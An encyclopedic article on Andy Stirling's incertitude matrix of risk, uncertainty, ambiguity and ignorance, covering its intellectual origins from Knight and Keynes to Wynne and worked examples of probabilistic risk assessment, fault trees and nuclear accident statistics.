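# Stirling's incertitude matrix of risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

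## Risk assessment and the four states Stirling distinguishes

The incertitude matrix is a two-by-two table for sorting the ways people can know too little about the consequences of a decision. Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy at the University of Sussex, has published versions of it since the late 1990s, mostly in work on energy, chemicals and genetically modified (GM) crops. Its four cells are risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance. Stirling gives each word a fixed meaning, though in ordinary English the first two are near synonyms and the other two are used fairly loosely. Earlier authors had drawn parts of the distinction, but he derives the whole table from the arithmetic of risk assessment.

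### What a risk assessment calculates

Engineers, toxicologists and regulators use probabilistic risk assessment to put a number on danger. The analyst lists the things that might happen, which this literature calls outcomes, and gives each one a probability, p, and a magnitude, m, which measures how bad it would be. The analyst then multiplies p by m for every outcome and adds up the products:

R = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ

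Statisticians call the result an expectation value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, analysts often measure magnitude in deaths, so that R is the expected number of deaths, and a different measure of severity would give a different risk. Money is another common unit because it allows comparison with the benefits.

Suppose a district council wants to know what flooding will cost it on one riverside road over the coming year. The figures in this example are invented.

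| Outcome | Probability in the year (p) | Damage (m) | p × m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flood | 0.755 | £0 | £0 |
| Minor flood, road closed for a week | 0.20 | £50,000 | £10,000 |
| Serious flood, surface washed away | 0.04 | £500,000 | £20,000 |
| Severe flood, bridge destroyed | 0.005 | £4,000,000 | £20,000 |
| Total (R) | 1 | | £50,000 |

The £50,000 is an average over many imagined years, and no single year will cost exactly that, but it is useful for comparing options. Suppose the council can afford either an embankment or a stronger bridge, at the same price. The embankment cuts the probability of a minor flood to 0.05 and of a serious one to 0.02, but does nothing against a severe flood. This lowers R to £32,500, a saving of £17,500 a year. The stronger bridge leaves the probabilities unchanged but reduces the damage from a severe flood to £1 million, which saves £15,000 a year. The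 embankment saves more, so the council should build it.

### Two kinds of knowledge

That recommendation depends on the probability of 0.005. A council has few records of a flood that comes once in two hundred years, and a hydrologist might defend 0.02 just as well. At 0.02 the stronger bridge saves £60,000 a year and the embankment still saves £17,500, which reverses the recommendation. The council could not see this from the calculation, which gives a figure exact to the pound whether the analyst took the probability from a century of measurements or guessed it.

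In nuclear safety, for example, regulators relied for many years on models that put a large radioactive release from a given reactor at less than once in 1,000,000 years on average. In *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, Stirling compares this with the historical record of one meltdown at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. He calculates that this is more than one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). With about 400 reactors in the world, the modelled figure implies a large release somewhere every 2,500 years, and the historical figure implies one every ten. The historical figure is also rough, because it rests on only four meltdowns, three of which followed a single tsunami. But the two figures differ by a factor of 250, and an error of that size in p makes the product wrong by the same factor, even if the analyst has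 measured m accurately.

Knowledge of outcomes can also be inadequate. The analyst needs it both to list the outcomes that the formula sums over and to give each one a magnitude. The council's table includes the cost of damage to a road but omits the meadow beside it. A flood there would drown the nests of wading birds, but it would also leave silt that the farmer is glad to have. Better flood records would not settle whether that is a harm, a benefit, or none of the council's business. They also would not help if the water broke open an old waste tip that everyone had forgotten, because the table would have no row in which to enter a probability for that event.

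An analyst therefore needs to know both what might happen and how likely it is, and may know one without the other. Stirling (2009), in *Ciencia, precaución y evaluación de riesgos*, the Spanish translation of a 2007 article, derives the matrix by treating knowledge of each parameter as either complete or problematic, which gives four logical combinations.

### The table and its four states

An early wording of the table is also the easiest to apply. It sorts situations by whether outcomes are well or poorly defined and whether there is any basis for probabilities. The examples in the cells come from *The Precautionary Approach to Risk Appraisal* (Stirling, 2003), a discussion paper for Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization.

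| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes poorly defined |
|---|---|---|
| **Some basis for probabilities** | RISK: routine floods, transport safety, known diseases | AMBIGUITY: the impacts of energy technologies, what counts as harm from GM crops |
| **No basis for probabilities** | UNCERTAINTY: many carcinogens, floods under climate change | IGNORANCE: BSE ("mad cow disease"), the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer |

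Flooding appears in the matrix under both risk and uncertainty. Where the climate is stable, old records are a fair guide to the likelihood of floods next year, so flooding belongs under risk. Once the climate shifts, it moves down a row to uncertainty, because the same river can produce the same kinds of damage but the records are no longer a reliable guide to how likely they are.

Risk, in this strict sense, is the state in which outcomes are well defined and there is a sound basis for their probabilities. A motor insurer that covers a hundred thousand ordinary drivers is in this position, because it knows what a claim is and can estimate fairly well from last year's claims how many it will receive. Stirling regards the formula as a powerful tool where both kinds of knowledge are good.

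Under uncertainty, the possible outcomes are well defined, but there is no sound basis for a single set of probabilities. A couple about to open a café know that their first year will end somewhere between a ruinous loss and a large profit. They have no figures for a café of that kind on that street, so an optimistic friend and a pessimistic one could give them quite different odds without either making a mistake. Stirling's own example from business is shareholder value. Everyone agrees to measure it in money, but the trading environment is too complex for anyone to say with confidence how well a firm will do.

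Ambiguity is the state in which people disagree about how to select, divide, measure or value outcomes, even after those outcomes have occurred. For example, a family home from a week's walking in the rain may disagree about whether it was a good holiday because one of them wanted rest, another wanted adventure and a third was worried about the cost. No probability is in doubt, since the holiday is over. Similarly, Stirling (2012) argues in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* that much of the controversy over GM crops is about what counts as harm to human health, ecosystems or the livelihoods of small farmers, more than about how likely an agreed harm is.

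The last state is ignorance, in which neither outcomes nor probabilities can be fully characterised, so surprise is possible. For example, someone brings home lilies and learns that they are poisonous to cats only when their cat falls ill. The buyer had not judged how likely this was, because the danger had never occurred to them.

Ignorance in Stirling's table includes both uncertainty and ambiguity, but his definition adds the possibility that some relevant factor is entirely unknown. People arguing over a holiday, or over the meadow by the road, know what they disagree about, whereas a person in a state of ignorance may disagree with nobody and feel sure that the list of possible outcomes is complete.

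All four terms describe what people know about a hazard, so the same hazard may fall under any of them. A vet who bought the lilies would not have been ignorant of the danger. Two well-informed people can therefore put one hazard in different cells. Stirling accepts this because, he writes, how anyone regards a body of knowledge is "inherently subjective". He also expects the states to occur together. The couple with the café may have good figures for the price of coffee, have none for the number of customers, and keep disagreeing about whether long opening hours count as success. For this reason Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, calls the scheme a heuristic and not a taxonomy.

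### Stirling and "science-based" advice

Stirling came to the subject as a campaigner. He worked as a field archaeologist and as an ecology and peace activist in the 1980s, then co-ordinated nuclear, disarmament and energy campaigns for Greenpeace International and sat on its board in the 1990s, according to *Professor Andrew Stirling*, an older profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. He took his doctorate at Sussex and stayed in its Science Policy Research Unit, where he is now an emeritus professor, according to the Research on Research Institute's profile *Andy Stirling*. He advised the UK government on its Advisory Committee on Toxic Substances and on the panel that reviewed the science of GM crops in 2003.

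Stirling's years at Greenpeace may well have influenced his choice of cases, since he once campaigned against nuclear power, one of his standard examples. The derivation of the table does not depend on that history, and anyone can check it against the formula.

In *Keep it complex*, a 2010 comment piece in *Nature*, Stirling criticises the widespread assumption that experts are most useful to policy-makers when they present one "definitive" interpretation of the evidence. Even experts who admit that they are unsure tend to express their doubts as measurable risk, which allows a minister to call the resulting decision "science-based". Stirling thinks this practice is misguided because it keeps dissenting interpretations from the people who have to decide and leaves the advice open to manipulation by anyone who needs a decision to look inevitable.

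Stirling's main example is a set of 63 studies, compiled by Sundqvist and Söderholm, that estimate the damage to health and the environment from eight ways of generating electricity. Each study converts the damage into money per unit of electricity, so that policy-makers can see which technology does least harm. Many give a single figure with a tiny margin of error or none at all. But the results for any one technology vary by several orders of magnitude, and the ranges for the eight technologies overlap so much that one could pick studies to support almost any ranking. A minister who is given only one study has no way of knowing this. Some of the variation must come from differences in date, place and scope, which a more careful comparison could remove.

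Stirling saw the same thing when he helped to set standards for toxic substances. Committee members could spend hours negotiating a single interpretation, when he thought it would have been more accurate to record the different ones and the reasons for each. The 2003 GM review came closer to what he wanted, because its reports set out gaps in knowledge and divergent views. Contemporaries described the result as neither a red nor a green light for the technology. Stirling says this openness helped supporters and critics of GM crops work together, since neither side had to win outright. He sat on the review panel, and he says its minutes recorded covert attempts to damage his career. He adds that nobody had repeated this kind of review by the time he wrote.

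In the same piece, Stirling says risk-based techniques can be appropriate for road and airline safety statistics, consumer products in normal use and the epidemiology of familiar diseases, though he warns that unforeseen possibilities can undermine them even there. He objects to using the formula where p, m or the list of outcomes has no sound basis, and to the confidence with which experts then report the answer.

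### Why he uses the word "incertitude"

"Uncertainty" is the obvious general word for incomplete knowledge, but Stirling already uses it for one cell of the table. Renaming the cell would not fully solve the problem, because analysts in many fields apply "uncertainty" to things they have expressed as probabilities, which are strictly risk. In *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, Stirling asks what word would then be left for a lack of confidence in the probabilities themselves. Stirling (2018), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Studies*, similarly complains that specialist uses of the term can blur important differences.

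He therefore uses "incertitude", an old dictionary word with almost no technical history, as the name for all four states and their mixtures. It includes risk because even an analyst with perfect probabilities does not know which outcome will occur. The motor insurer, for example, can forecast the number of claims but not who will crash. Outcomes can be benefits as well as harms, so the word does not imply danger. The couple with the café face incertitude about their profits as much as their losses.

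## Origins of the distinctions, from Knight and Keynes to Wynne

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) to explain why businesses make a profit at all. According to the theory of his day, competition should push the price of a good down to the cost of making it. Chance alone would not prevent this, because a firm that knows what share of its ventures will fail can spread the losses over all of them and treat them as a fixed cost, like rent, and so can its competitors. Knight concluded that profit depends on hazards that nobody can measure, so he needed to distinguish these from measurable ones.

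### Knight's three kinds of probability

An *a priori* probability comes from reasoning alone. If a die is known to be perfect, the chance of a six is one in six, and Knight thought it would be ridiculous to throw it a few hundred thousand times to check. A statistical probability comes from counting past cases. Insurers use records of past fires to estimate how many buildings in a town will burn down next year, because the number can't be worked out from first principles. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how the buildings are grouped. A timber warehouse and a stone church have different chances of fire, so actuaries keep dividing buildings into more uniform classes.

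Knight calls his remaining category the estimate, where there is no valid way to group cases. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge the factory. The manufacturer does some calculations, forms a view of how the extension will turn out, and may also feel, say, 70 per cent sure of that view. This figure differs from an insurer's fire rate, which is the proportion of a group of buildings that burns, because there is no group of factories, markets and years similar enough to this one to count. Knight therefore thinks it meaningless to speak of an objective probability that the manufacturer is right.

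Knight finds it hard to imagine anyone relying on a count of how many other firms succeeded when they extended their factories. He takes more seriously a count of how often this manufacturer has been right before, since firms choose and pay their managers largely on that basis, but he doubts that it yields a definite number. He also admits that statistical probabilities and estimates differ only in degree, because no two buildings are exactly alike and almost every decision has some precedent. The distinction between the rows of Stirling's table is likewise a matter of degree.

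In his next chapter, Knight calls measurable hazards "risk" and unmeasurable ones "uncertainty". He thought that someone facing a single isolated decision would act on an estimate much as they would on a known probability. But the difference matters to anyone who can pool many cases, because pooling turns measurable losses into a predictable cost and does much less to make unmeasurable losses predictable.

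Stirling's use of the two words is close to this, but Knight asks only about probabilities and does not ask separately whether the list of outcomes is complete. He comes closest to doing so in a single sentence, which he includes "for completeness" and does not develop, about events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. Stirling would put such events under ignorance.

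### Keynes on probabilities without numbers

John Maynard Keynes reached a similar position from logic. In his treatise on probability, also published in 1921, he defined a probability as the degree of belief that a body of evidence justifies in a conclusion, and argued that evidence often justifies some belief without fixing a number. In his example, someone setting out for a walk sees a high barometer, which suggests dry weather, and black clouds, which suggest rain. Keynes denies that rain must then be more likely than not, less likely than not, or as likely as not. There may be no rational way to weigh the barometer against the clouds, in which case the choice of whether to take an umbrella is arbitrary.

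People can rank some probabilities without being able to measure them. Brushwork typical of a certain painter makes it more likely that a picture is his, but nobody can say that it doubles the probability. Keynes thought that probabilities could be given numbers only in a special class of cases, such as a lottery in which every ticket has the same chance.

Keynes took an example from the English courts. A woman had reached the last 50 of a beauty competition with 12 prizes, then lost her chance of winning because the organiser breached their contract. The organiser argued that nobody could calculate the value of that chance, since it depended on his own taste. The judges held that a jury could still assign it a value. Keynes read the ruling as, in effect, awarding her 12/50 of the value of a prize, a fraction the court could reach only by ignoring part of the evidence, including that she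 had come top of her district.

Keynes also distinguishes the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence behind it. Suppose one urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers and another holds them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but more evidence supports that figure for the first urn. Relevant new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. The council's flood probability of 0.005 would have far more weight if it came from long records than if somebody had guessed it. The rows of Stirling's table sort probabilities by something like weight, since they depend on how sound the basis for a probability is, not on how large the probability is.

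Keynes was unsure whether the weight of arguments had much practical use, and he could find no rule for how much evidence to collect before acting. *John Maynard Keynes and Johannes von Kries* (1998) traces both this idea and his non-numerical probabilities to von Kries, a German logician, in 1886. Zappia (2023), in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, sees the non-numerical probabilities as the part of Keynes's book that still matters for decision theory. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage took the opposite view to Keynes and derived numerical probabilities from a person's choices between bets.

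Keynes (1937) returned to the subject in "The General Theory of Employment", an article defending his *General Theory* against reviewers. He wanted to explain why investment rises and falls so sharply. In his sense of the word, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. He saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability in these cases and wrote, "We simply do not know."

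People still have to decide. According to Keynes, they behave as if they had applied the formula of risk assessment to every advantage and disadvantage. But in practice they assume that the present is a good guide to the future and that current prices correctly reflect future prospects, and they copy the majority in case it is better informed. These habits work until something shakes people's confidence, and then everyone's opinion can change at once. Stirling makes much the same complaint about the minister who calls a decision "science-based", except that his concerns expert committees rather than investors.

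The economist Sheila Dow (2016), in *Uncertainty*, thinks it is a mistake to read Keynes as saying that people face either calculable risk or a complete lack of knowledge, because he allowed for degrees of uncertainty depending on how good the grounds for a belief are. She also contrasts his view with what most economists call ambiguity, in which information about the probabilities is missing but could in principle be obtained. No amount of information would remove uncertainty in Keynes's sense, because societies keep changing in ways that make a complete list of future events impossible. Dow suggests that Knight's uncertainty may belong with the economists' ambiguity.

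Stirling's uncertainty cell covers both probabilities that are not yet known and probabilities that cannot be known. A new pesticide may have no reliable probabilities because nobody has yet run the trials, and the price of copper in twenty years may have none because no trial is possible. Further research is a sensible response to the first problem but would not do much for the second, and the matrix does not separate them. The word "ambiguity" can also mislead readers of Stirling, because economists use it in the sense of Daniel Ellsberg's work on unknown probabilities, which is close to what Stirling calls uncertainty.

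### Outcomes missing from the list

G. L. S. Shackle, an English economist who began writing on the subject in the 1940s, saw a problem with the list of outcomes to which probabilities are assigned. Probabilities must add up to one, so an analyst needs either a complete list or a last entry for "anything else", with its own probability. Shackle saw no sensible way to choose that probability. He proposed measuring potential surprise instead, meaning how surprised a person would be if a given thing happened. His scale runs from no surprise to the surprise of seeing something the person had thought impossible.

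The couple with the café might not be at all surprised by a small loss, breaking even or a modest profit, so all three would score zero. If a friend then points out that the landlord may sell the building, they can add this to the list without changing the other scores. With probabilities, they would have to lower those of the other outcomes to make room for it. Shackle also observed that some decisions destroy the circumstances that gave rise to them. The couple cannot open the same café a hundred times to find out how often it fails.

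Brian Loasby took up ignorance in a 1976 book on how firms make decisions. He argued that managers work in partial ignorance, and that a theory which assumes they know all their options and the consequences leaves out much of their job. David Collingridge applied the idea to technology in 1980. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but at that stage nobody can foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and industries depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve this, and he advised governments to prefer technologies whose faults they could discover early and correct cheaply.

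In 1989 the social scientist Michael Smithson published a much larger classification than Stirling's. He calls the whole subject ignorance, and includes in it both error and irrelevance, meaning things that people leave out of account, some of them because they are taboo. Uncertainty is a branch of error in his scheme, and contains probability, vagueness and ambiguity. Stirling uses several of these words differently. He limits ignorance to a single cell of his matrix, and uses ambiguity to mean disagreement about outcomes, where Smithson means that something has several possible meanings. Smithson's scheme also covers the reasons why people do not know something, which Stirling's matrix does not record.

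### Post-normal science

In *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz (1993) ask what kind of science suits problems that are highly uncertain and matter a great deal to people. They place problems on a graph with two axes. The horizontal axis shows systems uncertainties. Technical uncertainties, which standard statistical routines can handle, are at the low end. Doubts about the reliability of a theory or method, which require professional judgement, are further along, and at the far end experts are close to the limit of what anybody knows. The vertical axis shows decision stakes, meaning all the costs, benefits and value commitments of the people affected by the decision.

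A problem near the corner, where uncertainties and stakes are both low, needs only applied science. A problem further out calls for professional consultancy, such as that of a doctor or an engineer, who must judge a case that is in some way unique and answer to a client for the result. Two competent professionals may well disagree. If either the uncertainties or the stakes are high, the problem belongs to what Funtowicz and Ravetz call post-normal science. The name refers to Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", the routine solving of puzzles between scientific revolutions.

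In 1993, Funtowicz and Ravetz gave sea-level rise as one of their examples. They considered every step from human activity to the climate, and from the climate to the height of the sea, extremely uncertain. But resettling people and rebuilding harbour cities would take so long that governments would have to begin before the scientists had finished their work. Under those conditions, they expected a policy's success to depend more on public agreement than on the forecasts.

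In ordinary research, other specialists check the quality of the work. For post-normal problems, Funtowicz and Ravetz would add everyone with a stake in the issue, forming what they call an extended peer community. Its members may know things the specialists do not. Local residents, for example, were the first to notice the pattern of symptoms that doctors now know as Lyme disease. Members may also see that a correct result does not apply to them. An average reading for a toxic substance can be good enough for a regulator and still hide short peaks that harm the most susceptible people.

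Residents are likely to be biased by self-interest and may lack theoretical knowledge. Funtowicz and Ravetz reply that experts lack practical knowledge and are less aware of their own biases. This is a fair reason to listen to both groups, but not a way to decide whom to believe when they disagree. For that decision, Funtowicz and Ravetz rely on open debate and further research. They cite lead in petrol, which people came to see as an unacceptable hazard before the evidence was conclusive. But they also mention dioxin, which experts repeatedly rated as more dangerous and then less dangerous, so debate evidently does not always settle the matter.

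Stirling also has two dimensions, but both concern how well people know the outcomes. Neither measures how much people stand to gain or lose, which Funtowicz and Ravetz consider, so a fatal disease and a late train can both fall under risk if the statistics are good. He shares their reason for involving the public. Stirling (1998) writes in *Risk at a turning point?* that participation is as much a matter of analytical rigour as of political legitimacy.

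### Wynne and the conditions an analysis assumes

Brian Wynne, a scholar of science studies at Lancaster University, came closest to Stirling's matrix. *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (Wynne, 1992) distinguishes risk, uncertainty, ignorance and indeterminacy. A later lecture, *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* (Wynne, 2019), restates the definitions. Wynne's definitions of risk, uncertainty and ignorance are close to Stirling's, and Wynne stresses that people in a state of ignorance do not even know which questions to ask.

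Indeterminacy concerns the conditions under which an analysis holds, many of which are social and may fail. In Britain around 1980, for example, government advisers judged the herbicide 2,4,5-T to be safe for farm workers who used it as instructed. The workers' union replied that the instructions were often missing, that protective clothing was not always available, and that labourers could not choose to spray only in suitable weather. Even if the toxicologists had measured everything correctly, they could still have been wrong about the danger, because it depended on how farms would use the chemical, which more laboratory work would not have shown. Wynne adds that scientists often forget the limited conditions behind a result and apply it where those conditions are absent.

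Wynne also thinks that scientific advisers have trouble admitting ignorance. At a public meeting in London in 2001, someone from a government commission on biotechnology asked the chair of the committee on releases of GM organisms whether it was reasonable for people to worry about "unknown unknowns". The chair asked which unknowns. When told that nobody could specify them in advance, the chair said it was impossible to respond and refused to add a warning about them to the committee's advice to ministers. Wynne takes this as a sign that some senior scientists do not understand the problem.

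The chair's position has some merit, because the committee had to judge one application at a time, and a doubt that applies equally to every product gives no reason to refuse any of them. Wynne replies that some products warrant more doubt than others. Nobody can measure ignorance, but it is likely to be greater where companies are hurrying to sell something based on a young science, and regulators can take that into account. He also recommends pursuing several alternative innovations, in case one turns out badly.

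### How the table took shape

Wynne says that he was the first to publish these distinctions and that Stirling elaborated and improved them. Stirling gives him credit as well. In a footnote to the table as it stood in 2001, he names Loasby, Smithson and Wynne as sources, along with his own paper of 1998. By then the four states had the names and positions that they have kept since. Several of the words mean something else in the older literature:

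| Stirling's term | Knight | Economists who follow Ellsberg | Wynne in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Risk | Risk | Risk |
| Uncertainty | Uncertainty | Ambiguity | Uncertainty |
| Ambiguity | No term | No term | No term |
| Ignorance | No separate term | No separate term | Ignorance |
| No cell in the table | No term | No term | Indeterminacy |

The main addition was ambiguity. The older schemes deal mostly with missing facts and don't cover disagreement about what counts as harm among people who have all the facts. In the 1998 paper, Stirling names two basic problems for risk assessment. One is ignorance, and the other is the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method can combine different people's preferences into one collective ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. He suggests dealing with both by testing how far results depend on their assumptions, scoring options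 on several criteria, and spreading investment over a range of less risky options.

By 2001, Stirling's matrix had a separate cell, ambiguity, for disagreement about outcomes. He attributed this disagreement to choices that analysts have to make before they calculate anything, such as where to draw the boundary of the system and how to compare a present harm with a future one. Two analysts can reasonably make different choices and get different results from the same data. Wynne included ambiguity in his own list in the 2019 lecture and described it as the question of what an issue means to people.

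Stirling's matrix has no cell for indeterminacy, and it is hard to see where one could go, because a false assumption about how people behave can undermine knowledge of either outcomes or probabilities. If farm workers spray without gloves, the analyst may have the wrong probability for a known illness or may have missed an illness. But leaving indeterminacy out has a drawback, because a hazard with excellent statistics is then classed as risk even when the decision in question will change the conditions that produced those statistics. Accident figures for quad bikes on farms, for instance, are a poor guide to what will happen when a seaside company rents the same bikes to tourists.

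The distinctions entered European policy through a report on science and precaution that Stirling edited in 1999 for the European Science and Technology Observatory (ESTO), a network of institutes that advised the European Commission. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* then tested many of the points from the ESTO studies against a large collection of historical cases. Its first lesson is that governments should acknowledge and respond to ignorance as well as uncertainty and risk, but it does not mention ambiguity.

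Later versions changed the wording of the axes and the use of the table more than the four states. Readers might infer from the 2001 column headings, "well defined" and "poorly defined", that better definitions would resolve ambiguity. The 2007 article's term, "problematic" knowledge, fits ambiguity better, since people may each define harm clearly but differently. In his 2010 *Nature* piece, Stirling filled the cells with methods suited to each state, so that a committee could use the table to look for alternatives to risk assessment. His 2012 article on bioscience gives more attention to power and to the pressures on advisers to treat uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance as risk.

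## Risk, where outcomes and probabilities are both well founded

A transport ministry can forecast next year's road deaths fairly well from last year's, because it knows what counts as a road death, a large country has thousands of them a year, and roads, cars and drivers change slowly.

Probabilistic risk assessment is sound under three conditions. The people who will use the result must agree on a list of outcomes. The analyst must have either enough comparable past cases to count or a model whose earlier predictions were right. Whatever produced the past cases must also keep working in the same way throughout the forecast period.

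### Where the conditions hold

Stirling's examples in *Nature*, such as road statistics and familiar diseases, meet these conditions, but he includes consumer products only "in normal use". A manufacturer may know how many people scald themselves each year while making tea with its kettle, but it can't use those records to predict what will happen if students start cooking noodles in it.

Stirling (2012) describes risk more generally in *Opening Up Scientific Incertitude*, the slides for a talk in Tokyo. He puts engineered components, closed deterministic systems, frequent incidents and familiar contexts under risk, and rare events, human factors and changing contexts under uncertainty. A closed deterministic system has no outside disturbances and always responds to the same input in the same way.

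Stirling warns against relying too much on aggregation, even in familiar areas. An accurate national average can still misstate the risk for almost everyone in the country. The average rate of road deaths per mile understates the danger to a teenager on a motorbike and overstates it for a passenger on a bus. Insurers deal with this by dividing drivers into classes, as Knight's actuaries did with buildings, but every division leaves fewer cases to count in each class.

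The slides list five methods under risk: aggregated probabilities, optimisation algorithms, decision trees, predictive models and Delphi exercises, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's answers in between. All five tend towards a single answer, which is reasonable if the outcomes and probabilities are well founded. Delphi is slightly out of place here, because experts can converge on a figure even if no one has the records to support it.

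### Fault trees and event trees

Some accidents are too rare to count, so engineers estimate their frequency from the failures of individual parts, which happen more often. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often its ventilators will lose power. It has mains electricity, two diesel generators in case the mains fails, and a battery for the ventilators in case the generators fail too.

A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes. Here, the failure is that no power arrives from the generators. This happens if both generators fail to start, or if the switch that connects them to the wards jams. Tests show that each generator fails on 2 per cent of attempts and the switch on 0.1 per cent. Where two things must both go wrong, the engineer multiplies their probabilities:

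0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

Where either of two things is enough, the engineer adds them. (Strictly, the engineer should then subtract the chance of both happening, but here it is negligible.)

0.0004 + 0.001 = 0.0014

An event tree starts from a trigger and works forwards, with a branch at each point where a safeguard may work or fail. The mains fails once every two years on average, or 0.5 times a year. If the generators then supply no power, there is a 10 per cent chance that the battery will run out before the mains comes back. Multiplying along each branch gives the frequency of each ending:

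| What happens after the mains fails | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Generators supply power | 0.5 × 0.9986 | 0.4993 |
| Generators supply no power, battery lasts | 0.5 × 0.0014 × 0.9 | 0.00063 |
| Generators supply no power, battery runs out | 0.5 × 0.0014 × 0.1 | 0.00007 |

The ventilators should therefore lose power about once in 14,000 years, a rate that no hospital could have found by keeping records. The fault tree also shows that a second switch would help more than a third generator, because the switch accounts for most of the 0.0014.

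Nuclear engineers build trees like these for whole power stations. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, describe three levels of analysis. The first estimates how often a reactor's core will be damaged, the second how much radioactivity will escape from the building and how often, and the third how that release would affect people and the environment.

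### Failures that share a cause

Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 is correct only if one generator's failure doesn't make the other more likely to fail. Suppose instead that the generators share a fuel tank, and that a quarter of each one's failures are due to dirty fuel, which stops both. The chance that both fail then rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0052. The ventilators will lose power about once in 3,200 years, although each generator is as reliable as before. The advice also changes, because a second switch would now help little, while a separate fuel tank would help a lot.

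The engineer may also have missed a way for the power to fail. If the generators, the switch and the battery are all in the basement, one flood could destroy them and cut off the mains too. A flood of that size every 500 years would stop the ventilators nearly thirty times as often as the trees predict, and better data on the generators would not reveal the omission. Since the engineer adds up the routes to a failure, missing one can only make the total too low.

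Both mistakes have happened in nuclear safety. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, reports that in 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure in one of its reactors at one in a million a year. The company reasoned that each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years, and it multiplied the three probabilities. In 2011, a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at Fukushima at once. Raju calculates that if each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing 12 would be about one in 100 billion.

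That sum is deliberately naive, and modern analyses do allow for common causes. But according to Sornette and colleagues, these analyses generally treat a power station as a closed system, consider one reactor at a time, and assume that the staff have a good safety culture and make only unintentional errors. An earthquake or a flood affects every reactor on a site, and may also cut the roads and power lines that the staff need in an emergency.

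### Counting nuclear accidents

The modelled rate that Stirling quotes for large releases, less than one in 1,000,000 reactor-years, is at the low end of what these analyses produced. Sornette and colleagues give typical results of one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 reactor-years for core damage, and about a tenth of that, one in 100,000 to one in 1,000,000, for a large release. According to Raju, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for a large-release rate of no more than one in 1,000,000, and the French company Areva claimed about one in 13 million for its newer design, the EPR.

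Stirling's historical rate of one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years counts one meltdown at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. It therefore implies about 16,000 reactor-years, roughly the cumulative total in 2014. Raju gives 15,247 by the end of 2012, and Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gives more than 19,000 by the end of 2021. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, counts 415 reactors in operation in 2026, so the total must now be about 21,000. There has been no large release since 2011, so the same four meltdowns now give a rate of about one per 5,200 reactor-years.

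Four is a small number, and with different luck it could easily have been two or seven. Statisticians allow for this with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing x events when the expected number is λ:

P(x) = e^(−λ) × λ^x ÷ x!

Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, calculate a 95 per cent interval for the event rate from four events in 16,000 reactor-years. An expected number of 1.09 events would give a 2.5 per cent chance of four or more, and an expected number of 10.24 would give the same chance of four or fewer. Dividing 16,000 by each expected number gives an interval from about one event per 14,700 reactor-years to one per 1,600.

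This Poisson interval assumes that the accidents were independent, but the three at Fukushima were not. Counting them as one event leaves two events in 16,000 reactor-years, or one in 8,000, and widens the interval to between one in 66,000 and one in 2,200. Rose and Sweeting count Fukushima once because the three meltdowns had the same cause. Raju considers this incorrect because all three reactors contribute to the reactor-years in the denominator. Raju's count is right for estimating the average chance that a given reactor will melt down, but the count of two is safer for testing the models because the interval is based on independent events.

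If the true rate of such events were one in 1,000,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing two or more in 16,000 reactor-years would be about 0.01 per cent. At one in 100,000, the other end of the modelled range, it would be about 1.2 per cent. The record is therefore very hard to reconcile with the lower rate, which Stirling quotes, and fairly hard to reconcile with the higher one. Sornette and colleagues make a similar comparison and call the discrepancy worrying, but warn that broad conclusions from so few events are unreliable.

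The count also depends on what qualifies as an accident:

| Count | Events | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirling: meltdowns with a large release | 4 | about 16,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one event | 2 | about 16,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Rose and Sweeting: core melts in power reactors, with Fukushima as one event | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Raju: core damage in commercial reactors, with Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |

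Rose and Sweeting's rate is close to Stirling's only by coincidence. Their four accidents are Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island in 1979 and a British accident in 1967. There is less disagreement about which accidents harmed the surroundings. Even the World Nuclear Association, the industry's own body, names Chernobyl and Fukushima in *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* as the only accidents that gave the public radiation doses above those from natural sources.

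### Replies to the comparison

Some nuclear experts object that every reactor is unique, so a world average describes none of them. Chernobyl, for example, was a Soviet design that Western countries never built. Leaving it out leaves only one event, Fukushima, and one event in 16,000 reactor-years is compatible with a rate anywhere from one in 2,900 to about one in 630,000. That range still narrowly excludes one in 1,000,000 but no longer excludes one in 100,000.

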